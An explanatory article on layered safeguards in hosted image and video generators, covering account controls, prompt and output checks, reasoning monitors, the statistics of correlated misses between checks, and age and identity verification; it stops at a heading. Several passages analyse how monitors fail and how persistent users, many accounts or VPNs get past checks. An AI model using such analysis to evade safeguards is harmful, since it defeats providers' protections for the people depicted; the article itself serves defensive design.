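# Layered safety in hosted image, video and audio generators: access controls, input checks, safeguards during generation and output moderation

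## The path of one request through a hosted image or video service

Generative media models produce images, video or audio from a written instruction, called a prompt, and often from files the user uploads with it. Many people use these models through a hosted service, where the model stays on the provider's servers and users send requests from an app or through a programming interface (API). The API lets other companies build the model into their own products. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

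Some requests break the provider's content policy. Such requests, and the pictures they produce, are usually called violative. Providers try to stop violative material with a series of safeguards, called layers, between the prompt and the finished file. One layer covers the user's account, another covers the prompt and uploads, and another covers the result.

### What hosting allows

A developer can also publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and let people run it on their own computers. The developer can train such a model to avoid certain subjects and ship a filter with it, but the filter runs on the user's computer, so the user can switch it off. The developer does not see what people ask for and cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be easy to misuse.

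A host is in a much stronger position because every request reaches its servers with an account attached. The host can refuse a request before generation starts, stop generation partway, or discard the finished file before anyone sees it. It can also compare a request with earlier ones from the same account. Because there is only one installation to update, the host can quickly change the safeguards for all users at once.

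The provider loses this control once a user downloads the file, which can then be shared anywhere. A person whom one service refuses can also turn to a model with public weights. Inspecting every request also intrudes on the privacy of people whose requests are harmless.

### What the policies forbid

The most serious category is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude depictions of an identifiable person made or shared without their consent, is nearly as serious. Policies also cover deceptive images of real people, gore, extremist material and content that encourages self-harm. When OpenAI tested its ChatGPT Images 2.5 service in September 2026, it sorted its test prompts into nine groups, including hate, political content, abuse, criminal wrongdoing and a mixed group for subjects such as religious figures and compromising pictures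 of real people.

Improvements that make an image model more useful can also make its deceptive images more convincing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that keeps people in reference photos more recognisable when it moves them into new settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published the same day, warns that without safeguards the added realism could produce more convincing deepfakes. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards.)

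A less obvious category of harmful output is an image that contains dangerous instructions. A model that can draw a clear, accurate infographic can draw one about making a toxin, and a filter that checks only the text of a chat would miss it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, describes how the company tested for this before release. Staff prompted the model for images that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert reviewed the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the image accurate enough that it might help. OpenAI responded with a special version of its biological safety policy for images. For the next version, Images 2.5, it adapted tests from its language models, prompted the image model to draw both its reasoning and its answer, and graded only the answer. The new models stayed below the company's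 "High" risk level for biology, but OpenAI kept the special policy in force.

A checker can often detect gore from the picture alone. Deception and missing consent are harder to detect because they depend on facts outside the file, such as who the person is, whether they agreed, and whether the event took place.

### From account to monitoring

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a real local councillor and writes "show this man being led away in handcuffs". Together, the photo and text are a request for false evidence of an arrest. OpenAI lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things its safeguards should protect against, so a request like this ought to be blocked at some stage. But a check of the text or the photo alone would find no reason to block it, because a crime novelist might want the same scene and the photo may well come from the council's own website.

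The request passes through six stages, and the ChatGPT Images 2.5 service is a good concrete case because OpenAI has described most of them. (Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026, so the details below are those of September.)

Before examining a request's content, the provider can know from the user's account whether they are an adult or a minor, whether a business contract applies, and whether the account has a record of violations. These facts can determine which features the user can access and how strict the later checks will be.

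Input checks come next, testing the prompt and any uploaded files before generation starts. OpenAI runs two rounds of them. In the first, which it calls "upstream refusals", language models compare the request with the policy and refuse it if it fails, before the image model receives anything. A request that passes goes to the image generation system, where OpenAI runs what it calls a safety reasoning model. This is a reasoning monitor, a multimodal model (one that takes in images as well as text) that a developer has trained to reason about a written policy and judge content against it. The monitor examines all the text and images about to enter the generator, and if any of it violates the policy, generation does not start.

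The safeguard that matters most for the councillor is a combined analysis of uploaded images and prompts, which looks for malicious edits. OpenAI mentions it only briefly and does not name the component that performs it. The monitor is the most likely candidate, because it receives both the image and the prompt and OpenAI trained it to reason about the intent behind prompts. The April description of Images 2.0 has almost the same layout but lists no combined analysis, and it attributes the upstream refusals to classifiers (models that score content for a category such as gore) rather than to the language models in the September description. The omission is not enough to conclude that the April service never considered photo and prompt together. But a host can make this kind of change in under five months, for every user, without updating software on anyone's computer.

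Generation is the third stage. OpenAI's account of the Images 2.5 safety stack includes no checks that run during generation, though other systems have safeguards at this stage.

The service checks the finished picture before showing it to the user. In OpenAI's service, the same monitor checks the pictures and blocks any it flags as violating the policy. This output check is useful even after two rounds of input checks, because a model can add something the prompt did not mention and an input check can be wrong. In OpenAI's own test, which used prompts designed to produce violative images, such an image got past every layer in about 1% of attempts.

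A picture that passes goes to the user with a provenance mark, metadata or a watermark recording that AI made the file. The last stage, monitoring, can take place long after delivery. For biological misuse, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to check past conversations for patterns that no single request would reveal, and it sometimes suspends the account.

Developers who use the API can sometimes tell which stage blocked a request. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Issue*, reproduces an error message that lists the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The prompt asked for a surreal 1980s-style aerobics show with two hosts in goth make-up and leotards, and the user complained that ChatGPT always accepted what the API refused. If this one user's account is accurate, the prompt passed the input checks and the check on the finished picture blocked the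 request.

### Sora 2

Much of the public evidence on video comes from Sora 2, a discontinued OpenAI service whose model generated video with speech and sound effects. OpenAI launched it on 30 September 2025 with an app that included a social feed. The company shut the app and the website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* attributes the decision to a plan to move computing power to coding tools and business customers, so safety does not appear to have been the reason. By October OpenAI was planning a revival, as reported in The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, but the documents about Sora 2 describe a past design and should not be read as descriptions of a later version.

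Sora 2's design resembled the one for still images, with more material to check. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes text and image classifiers that could block a prompt before generation. After generation, the service scanned frames from the video, a transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene. CSAM classifiers and a reasoning monitor could then block the result. OpenAI presented this second round of checks as a defence against users who had got around the first.

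At launch the company also accepted no video uploads, restricted uploads of photos that showed realistic people, and blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in through a feature called cameo. These restrictions would probably have stopped the councillor request before any check had to interpret it. They also block some legitimate uses, but they do not depend on a model's judgement of what the user intends.

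### How a diffusion or flow model makes an image

Most of the well-known image and video generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both learn to turn noise into pictures.

During training, the developer takes a picture, which a computer stores as a long list of numbers x, and mixes it with a list of random numbers n of the same length. For a flow model the usual recipe is

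x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·n

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure static. The model receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption, and it has to predict n − x, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Classic diffusion models use different mixing weights and usually predict the noise itself, but the principle is the same. After a very large number of such exercises, the model can look at a half-ruined picture with a caption and make a good guess at what lies underneath.

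To make a new picture, the service starts from pure static. The model predicts the direction towards noise, the service moves the numbers a small distance the opposite way, and the model predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. Each round is a denoising step, and a run may take from a handful of steps to several dozen. The model receives the prompt in numerical form at every step, so the prompt influences each one. Broad layout tends to settle early and fine detail late. In the councillor's picture, three standing figures would be recognisable well before a face or a pair of handcuffs. For an edit, the model also receives the uploaded photo, which is how the man's features carry over into the new scene.

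Most of these models work on a compressed representation, called a latent, rather than directly on pixels. In one common design, a separate network compresses a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from more than 3 million numbers to about 65,000. The denoising happens on the latent, and a decoder turns it back into pixels only at the end. A filter trained on ordinary photographs cannot process a latent, and decoding an early one produces mostly blur. A provider that wants to stop a run midway therefore needs a check built for that purpose.

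Some services may not use diffusion. When OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it presented the feature as a new approach compared with its earlier DALL·E models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes it as embedded "deep in the architecture" of the general-purpose model. OpenAI does not state in the Images 2.5 card whether the current models use diffusion. Checks on the prompt and the finished picture work either way, but safeguards that act on denoising steps work only with models that have those steps.

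### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier typically outputs a score, such as 0.83 for gore on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it.

Such a check can miss a violative item or stop an acceptable one (a false block). Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are violative, and the check stops 90 of them along with 198 of the 9,900 acceptable requests. Its recall, the share of violative items it catches, is 90%, and its false block rate, the share of acceptable items it stops, is 2%. Its precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is only 31% (90 of 288), because acceptable requests are so much more common than violative ones.

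Lowering the threshold catches more content that violates policy but also blocks more acceptable content. Google advises developers to measure both kinds of error and adjust the threshold until the balance suits the application. It also warns that errors may affect some groups more than others. An early version of Perspective, its tool for scoring abusive comments, gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Google attributes this to training data in which comments mentioning those groups are more often abusive. At 4 billion images a week, wrongly blocking even 1% would mean roughly 40 million refusals.

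A service can apply different thresholds to different users and content. For Sora 2, OpenAI used stricter thresholds for users it believed to be under 18, even stricter ones when an upload seemed to show a minor, and stricter ones for videos in the social feed. For each category, it reported recall, which is the share of violating content caught, and the share of acceptable content that got through. Recall means little on its own because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

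Measured recall also depends on who decides which pictures violate the policy. In the Images 2.0 tests, an automated grader judged each picture ten times and OpenAI used the consensus, so the reported figure is recall relative to that grader's judgments. If the grader and the monitor miss the same kinds of violations, the test counts those pictures as safe and the reported recall is too high.

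## Why several imperfect checks are used, and what they cost

When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the better of its two layers of checks missed about one in eight pictures that violated its policies. Lowering a check's threshold catches more of these pictures but also blocks more acceptable ones. A provider can instead add another check that examines something different, such as the prompt rather than the picture. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the two checks miss the same things.

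### Defence in depth and Swiss cheese

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem before image generators existed, and they adopted defence in depth, which uses a series of safeguards so that a failure in one need not lead to harm. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017) dates the approach's arrival in nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s.

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the idea grew. Designers began by placing several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world, then realised that the barriers also needed protection. Early schemes had three levels: cautious design, control of the plant when something started to go wrong, and equipment to contain an accident. Later schemes added ways to manage severe accidents and an emergency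 response outside the plant. These five levels first appeared in a 1988 report, according to Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017). The emergency response exists because all the earlier levels can fail, and account monitoring has a similar role in an image service.

According to the IAEA report, the levels must be independent so that a failure at one does not weaken the next. Fires and floods are a particular worry because they can damage several levels at once, so plants keep redundant safety equipment physically apart.

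In the best-known illustration of this idea, the psychologist James Reason compared each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese (*Human error*, 2000). The holes are weaknesses that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident can happen when holes in many slices briefly line up.

James Reason distinguished between mistakes that people make on the spot and weaknesses that designers or managers built in earlier, which can go unnoticed for years. An image service can have both. A moderator who approves the wrong picture makes a mistake that affects only that picture. A written policy that omits a type of harm is a built-in weakness, and every check based on that policy has the same gap.

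The metaphor is so popular that people often use it loosely. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people, most of them healthcare quality and safety professionals, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole, but only 32% chose adding a slice.

AI developers and advisers have adopted the idea too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers of defence for general-purpose AI. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) warns that some practitioners mistake a single well-trained model for a layered defence. It calls such a model a donut. More safety training may shrink the hole in its defences, but the service still has only one layer of defence.

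### Combining two checks

Suppose one check has recall r1 and another has recall r2, so that they miss shares of 1 − r1 and 1 − r2. If the misses are independent, a miss by one check gives no information about whether the other will miss the same item. The share that gets past both is then the product of the two miss rates, and

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

If two checks fail independently, one with 90% recall and one with 80% would together catch 98%, because the second would catch 80% of the 10% that the first missed. Each further check multiplies the combined miss rate by its own, so the calculated chance of failure falls quickly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which it falls to one in ten billion, again assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

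OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains data that can test that assumption on a real service. OpenAI generated images from 3,112 prompts designed to produce violative content. For each image that an automated grader marked as violative, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt layer would have caught it and whether the image layer would have. A live service cannot easily collect this data because a blocked prompt never produces an image for the image layer to check.

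OpenAI ran the test in instant mode, the standard way of generating an image, and in thinking mode, where the system reasons and can use tools before generating the image. Thinking mode produced so few images that violated policy that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. The independence row in this table shows the formula's results for OpenAI's counts.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
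|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
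| Expected to be missed by both if independent | about 20 (2.9%) | about 56 (12.0%) |
| Generated images that were safe or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 violative pictures and the prompt layer missed 156. If these misses were independent, about 20 pictures would have got past both layers, but 27 did. The prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image layer missed, or 69%, compared with 77.2% of all violative pictures. So the pictures that the image layer missed were also somewhat harder for the prompt layer to catch.

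There is a standard way to express the size of this overlap. If m1 and m2 are the two miss rates, then

joint miss rate = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this equation to study safeguards for language models. When ρ is zero it reduces to simple multiplication. OpenAI's counts give a ρ of about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode, both of which are small. Even the instant-mode result is only weak evidence of correlation, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty if the two layers were independent.

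The simple formula predicted slightly better results than this test showed. The extra layer was clearly worth having, because it cut missed pictures from 87 to 27 in instant mode.

### Lower recall with the same result

Almost the same share of attempts ended safely in both modes, even though recall was much lower in thinking mode (87.5% against 96.1%). Thinking mode made fewer pictures that broke the rules in the first place, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn such requests into acceptable ones.

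The share of attempts that end in an undetected violative picture equals the share that produce a violative picture multiplied by the share of those pictures that the checks miss. This is about 0.87% for instant mode (22.0% × 3.9%) and about 0.84% for thinking mode (6.7% × 12.5%). Recall is therefore of little use for judging the safety of a whole service unless the reader also knows how often the model produces violative material.

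I would expect a better result than this from thinking mode, on the independence assumption.

In thinking mode, the model redirects some requests, which works like an additional layer and removed about 70% of the violative pictures. If this layer's failures were unrelated to those of the checks, the share of undetected pictures should also have fallen by about 70%, to roughly 0.26%, but it hardly fell. The checks would apparently have caught most of the pictures that thinking mode avoided making.

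The prompt layer's results also support this. OpenAI used the same prompts in both modes, but the prompt layer caught 77% of the violative cases in instant mode and only 48% in thinking mode. The prompts that still produced violative pictures after the model had reasoned about them were probably the subtler ones. OpenAI does not give this explanation, and there are others. For example, thinking mode can search the web and plan a picture in more detail, so it may have produced different violative pictures from the same prompts.

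Nobody can repeat the calculation for the next version, Images 2.5, because the results OpenAI published in September show only how each test ended, not what each layer caught.

### Why separate checks miss the same items

Checks can miss the same items even when different people build them independently. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and deciding the output by vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, shows why programs written by independent teams do not generally fail independently.

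Their argument carries over to safety checks. Some violative requests are harder to recognise than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a check misses request x, if we pick the check at random from all those that competent teams might build. Two separately built checks will both miss that request with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all requests gives

joint miss rate = (mean miss rate)² + variance of difficulty

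The variance measures how much θ(x) differs from one request to another. It is never negative, so under this model two checks cannot do better on average than independence predicts. They match the prediction only if every request is equally difficult.

Suppose half of all violative requests are blatant, and a typical check misses 1% of them. The other half are subtle, and a typical check misses 39%. The average miss rate is 20%. Two checks both miss 7.6% of requests, the average of 0.01² and 0.39², compared with 4% if their misses were independent across all requests. The joint rate is higher because a request that one check misses is very probably subtle, so the other check has a 38% chance of missing it too. A third check of the same type would reduce the joint miss rate to 3.0%, compared with 0.8% under independence.

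John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

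Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the million cases. Instead, this happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, including two on which eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others.

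### Making the checks different

There is a way to do better than Eckhardt and Lee's model allows, which is to build the checks by deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Instead of one measure of difficulty, each method has its own, and

joint miss rate = (mean for A × mean for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

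The covariance is positive if the same requests tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if requests that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the requests that are subtle for method A are blatant for method B, and vice versa. Each method still misses 20% overall, but one of them misses only 1% of any given type of request. Together they miss 0.39%, about a tenth of the rate expected if their misses were independent.

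A prompt check and a picture check already differ in this way for some content. A user can ask for a nude picture without using explicit words, which makes the request harder for a text check to recognise, but the nudity is still visible in the result. In the councillor example, however, neither the prompt nor the picture shows that no arrest took place. We should therefore expect the layers to miss the same cases more often with deceptive pictures than with nudity, although OpenAI's test combined all categories and cannot show whether they do.

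Testing can make checks more alike over time. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that some kinds of testing improve each version of a program but reduce the differences between versions. This could happen if a provider used the same test prompts to repair both its prompt check and its output check. Both would improve on those prompts, and the remaining gaps would increasingly be the ones those prompts did not cover.

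A second check can still be worth adding. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that using diverse versions of software improves reliability. The size of the improvement is hard to measure because nobody can safely assume that the versions fail independently.

### Shared weaknesses and deliberate attacks

A single shared weakness can matter more than all the separate ones. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that something defeats two barriers together from the chance that each fails on its own. Call the shared chance q and the separate ones q1 and q2. The joint failure rate is then

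q + (1 − q)·q1·q2

If two barriers each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, both fail together 1% of the time. A shared weakness that defeats both in another 1% of cases raises the total to about 2%. If the provider then halved the first barrier's independent failure rate to 5%, both would still fail together about 1.5% of the time.

The checks in an image service have several likely sources of shared weakness. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled pictures may both be weak on anything those pictures did not include. Two models that judge content against the same policy text will both be affected by its gaps and ambiguities. A provider can also use one model to check both inputs and outputs, as OpenAI does with its reasoning monitor. The two checks still examine different material, but an error in how the model applies the policy would affect both. OpenAI's separate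 upstream check offers some protection against that.

Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. The models were answering exam questions, so the exact figures do not carry over to image checks.

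The same problem affects the automated grader in OpenAI's test. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge tended to overrate less accurate models, particularly those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models were wrong on six of 46 hard science questions. Taking the consensus of ten judgments does not correct a mistake that all ten share. Any violative picture that the grader and both layers miss is absent from the 685, so the true overlap between the layers may be larger than measured.

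The Swiss cheese model also leaves out people who look for the holes, since Perneger describes it as emphasising randomness rather than deliberate action. Someone who wants a fake arrest photograph can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had the 0.87% chance of success seen in OpenAI's instant-mode test, and attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give about a 58% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined user learns from refusals. Keeping a record of refusals for each account gives a provider a defence against this persistence, which it lacks if it judges every request separately.

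Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small language model against automated attackers that adapted to them. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. A classifier trained to recognise policy violations reduced this to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. When the researchers switched to another kind of attacker, the classifier let through 19%. Much of the overlap between safeguards arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. The test used an old model with weak safety training, so the percentages are a poor guide to current services. But it does show that a service with seven safeguards can depend almost entirely on one, so the number of layers is a poor measure of protection.

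### What extra checks block by mistake

Every added check brings its own false blocks.

A hypothetical service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) violate its policies. It has two checks and blocks anything that either one flags. Each check wrongly flags 1% of acceptable requests, and their combined recall is 96.1%, as in the instant-mode test. The other rates are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the share of ordinary requests that violate its policies or the false block rate of each layer.

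The service blocks 961 of the 1,000 violative requests. If the two checks' false alarms are independent, it also blocks 1.99% of the 999,000 acceptable requests, or about 19,900. Fewer than 5% of the blocked requests would then be violative.

With the image layer alone, which has 87.3% recall, the service would stop 873 violative requests and block about 10,000 acceptable ones. Adding the prompt layer would stop another 88 violative requests and block another 9,900 acceptable ones. That is about 112 false blocks for each additional violative request stopped, compared with about 11 for the image layer alone. A provider would probably accept that ratio for CSAM but might not for mild gore.

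A service can instead block only when both checks agree. This would reduce the false blocks in the example to about 100, again assuming independent false alarms. But in OpenAI's instant-mode test, only 469 of the 685 violative pictures were caught by both layers, so recall would fall from 96.1% to 68.5%. As a compromise, a service can let either check block content in the most serious categories and require both to agree for the rest.

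If the checks tend to wrongly block the same requests, the "either" rule blocks fewer acceptable requests than the example suggests, though still at least the 1% that one check blocks alone. But layers can also interfere with one another, for instance when one changes the text that the next receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their seven safeguards together would wrongly refuse 60% of acceptable prompts, but the full set refused 83% when they ran it. A provider therefore needs to measure false blocks on the complete service.

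In OpenAI's March 2025 tests of image generation in GPT-4o, an extra layer improved safety slightly but blocked many more acceptable requests. With prompt and output blocking, the service avoided unsafe results in 96.9% of the relevant cases and allowed 89.9% of acceptable requests. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised the safety figure to 97.5% but reduced the share of acceptable requests allowed to 83.0%.

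For Sora 2, OpenAI published how often its output checks missed videos that broke its rules and how often they flagged acceptable ones, broken down by category. It tested the checks on videos made from thousands of prompts by testers who were trying to break the rules, using a version of the model that did not refuse.

| Category | Violative content caught | Acceptable content allowed |
|---|---|---|
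| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content or adult nudity, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Hate and extremism | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content or adult nudity, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the policy | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Gore and violence | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The self-harm checks caught the largest share of violative videos and also blocked the largest share of acceptable ones, 5.4%. A stricter threshold for self-harm would explain both results, and OpenAI may have set one because it considered a miss especially dangerous. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not publish its thresholds. The checks may also have blocked acceptable videos because a film about recovery from self-harm can look a lot like one that encourages it.

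In the other categories, both errors were sometimes lower together. The checks for sexual content made both less often when a real person's likeness was involved, and the extremism checks made both less often than the violence checks. A better check, or an easier category, can reduce both errors at once. The percentages come from deliberately difficult material, so they probably overstate how often the checks would have blocked ordinary users.

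### Which check should run first

Each check takes time and computing power, so providers usually run the least demanding ones first. A list of forbidden words takes almost no computing power, while a reasoning monitor has to run a large model. *PRIME Guardrails*, a proposed safety framework for text and image generators, first applies word rules, then compares meanings, and then uses trained classifiers. It can stop as soon as it has an answer. For images, it checks the prompt before generation and the picture afterwards.

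The best order depends on each check's cost and the share of requests it stops. Suppose check A costs *a* per request and stops a share *s* of requests, while check B costs *b* and stops a share *t*. The average cost per request is *a* + (1 − *s*)*b* if A runs first and *b* + (1 − *t*)*a* if B runs first. A should therefore go first if it costs less per request stopped, which means *a*/*s* is smaller than *b*/*t*.

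Running the less demanding check first can save very little computing. Suppose a classifier uses 1 unit of computing per request, a monitor uses 50, and each stops 2% of requests. Running the classifier first uses an average of 50 units per request, and running the monitor first uses 50.98. The difference is small because almost every request is acceptable and goes through both checks in either order. An early prompt check saves more by keeping blocked requests from reaching the generator, which probably uses far more computing than either check.

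A provider can save much more by letting the cheap classifier approve requests as well as reject them. If the classifier approved 90% outright and sent only the doubtful 10% to the monitor, the average cost would fall from 50 units to 6. But most requests would then go through only one of the two checks, and the monitor could not catch violating requests that the classifier confidently approved. An output check that examines every picture would restore some of the lost overlap between checks.

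Running checks during generation can shorten the wait for users. However, the service must hold each picture until every check has finished, and it wastes the computing used on any picture whose prompt turns out to break its rules.

### When a check does not answer in time

A check can also crash or take too long, and the service must then either block the picture (failing closed) or release it (failing open).

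Rail signalling is a simple example of failing closed. Knight and Leveson describe a system around Gothenburg in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs gave different outputs. Stopping the trains was inconvenient but safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the flap controls on the Airbus A310 disconnected when their two programs gave different outputs, and the crew used backup procedures to continue the flight and land. An image service is much more like the railway, because it can show nothing and make the user wait.

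According to the IAEA report, having several layers of defence does not justify continuing to operate a nuclear plant without one of them. An image generator that followed this rule would have to block every picture whose output check had timed out.

When a check fails, the choice between releasing and blocking a picture is less obvious for minor violations. Suppose the image layer times out at random on 1% of the million requests in the earlier example. If the service released those pictures whenever the prompt layer had found nothing wrong, about two more violative pictures would get through. If it blocked them, it would delay or lose about 10,000 acceptable requests. Avoiding that may justify letting through two extra pictures with too much gore, but it would not justify letting through two of child sexual abuse.

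However, time-outs tend to happen together when a service is busy or a server fails, and a fault that slows one check may slow others on the same machines. A service that releases unchecked pictures could then lose several layers at once, just when it is handling the most requests. The provider can avoid much of this dilemma by holding each picture and retrying the check, though users wait longer. If the second attempt fails too, the provider can block the picture when the check covers a serious category and use a simpler backup check for other categories. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not describe what the service does when a check times out.

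## Access controls on users and business customers

A host can prevent some misuse before it examines any prompt by limiting who can use the service, which features they get and how much they can generate. These access controls need very little computing, and they fail for different reasons than content checks do. Careful wording may get a prompt past a classifier, but it does not help someone whose account cannot upload photos. Access controls are crude, though, because a user's age and payment details tell the host very little about what the user intends.

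### Accounts, payment and rate limits

The simplest control is to make people log in, which lets the host record refusals by account and block users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for companies that build on its models, recommends registration and suggests linking it to an existing account such as Gmail or LinkedIn. It says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further.

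Each of these steps makes a replacement account harder to get. A new email address is free. A payment card is harder to replace and usually links the account to a name that a bank has checked, although that name won't be the user's if the card is stolen. Requiring a paid subscription has a similar effect, and xAI limited some of Grok's image tools to paying subscribers in January 2026. But payment isn't evidence of good intentions, because some people will pay for abusive images.

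A rate limit caps how much an account can generate in a given period, and the host needs only a running count to enforce it. With the 0.87% chance of success per attempt used earlier, someone limited to 10 pictures a day would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one undetected violative picture each day. They would need ten days to make 100 attempts, which would give them a 58% chance. With ten accounts, they could make those 100 attempts in one day, so a rate limit does little to stop them if new accounts are free.

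The limit also has to count pictures, not just requests. According to OpenAI's *Create image*, the technical reference for its image API, one request can ask for up to ten pictures, so a cap on requests alone could allow up to ten times as many pictures as requests.

### Predicting and verifying age

A host can estimate a user's age from signs such as how they use the account (age prediction), or it can ask for proof, such as an identity document (age verification).

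OpenAI barred children under 13 from Sora 2. It applied stricter thresholds to other users who it thought might be minors, but the system card does not explain how it identified them at launch. The card lists age prediction among the features OpenAI was still investing in.

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age predictor recognises 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The service would give teenage settings to 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people with those settings would be adults. It would give adult settings to the other 10,000 minors. If the service let the misclassified adults prove their age with a document, it would check up to 45,000 adults' documents, instead of the 900,000 it would check if it verified everyone. The 10,000 minors the predictor missed would never have to prove their age. Verifying everyone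 would catch many of them, though not a teenager who borrows a parent's login.

OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to the social feed and to uploads that seemed to show a minor, whatever the user's age. A wrong guess about a viewer's age therefore mattered less in the feed. The upload rule also covered adults' accounts, which can easily contain photos of children.

### Verifying identity

OpenAI may require verification before a customer can use its image models through the API. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two types of verification, and a customer may need either or both. For business verification, the organisation supplies its legal name, its address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. For identity verification, an individual photographs a physical government ID from a supported country and may also have to take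 a selfie.

Each individual can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to a block. This limit is probably more useful against repeat offenders than the document itself, because people can easily open new email accounts but rarely have several passports.

However, the person who verifies their identity is often not the person who writes the prompts. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), an analyst, Litan, noted that OpenAI was verifying organisations and not their individual users. A verified company can therefore pass on requests from any number of unverified people.

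### Regional limits

A host can switch off a feature in certain countries, for example where the law forbids it. It usually works out where a user is from their internet address or billing details. A user can hide their internet address with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another country. Billing details are harder to disguise but can be wrong for someone who has moved.

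Regional rules can also shut out people whom the host meant to admit. A developer in Sweden described one such case, involving Google's video model Veo, in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation*, a post on Google's developer forum. According to the developer, Google's documentation allowed users in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa only one setting for generating people, which was to allow adults. The developer reported that the service rejected requests with that setting as unsupported.

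### The staged release of Sora 2

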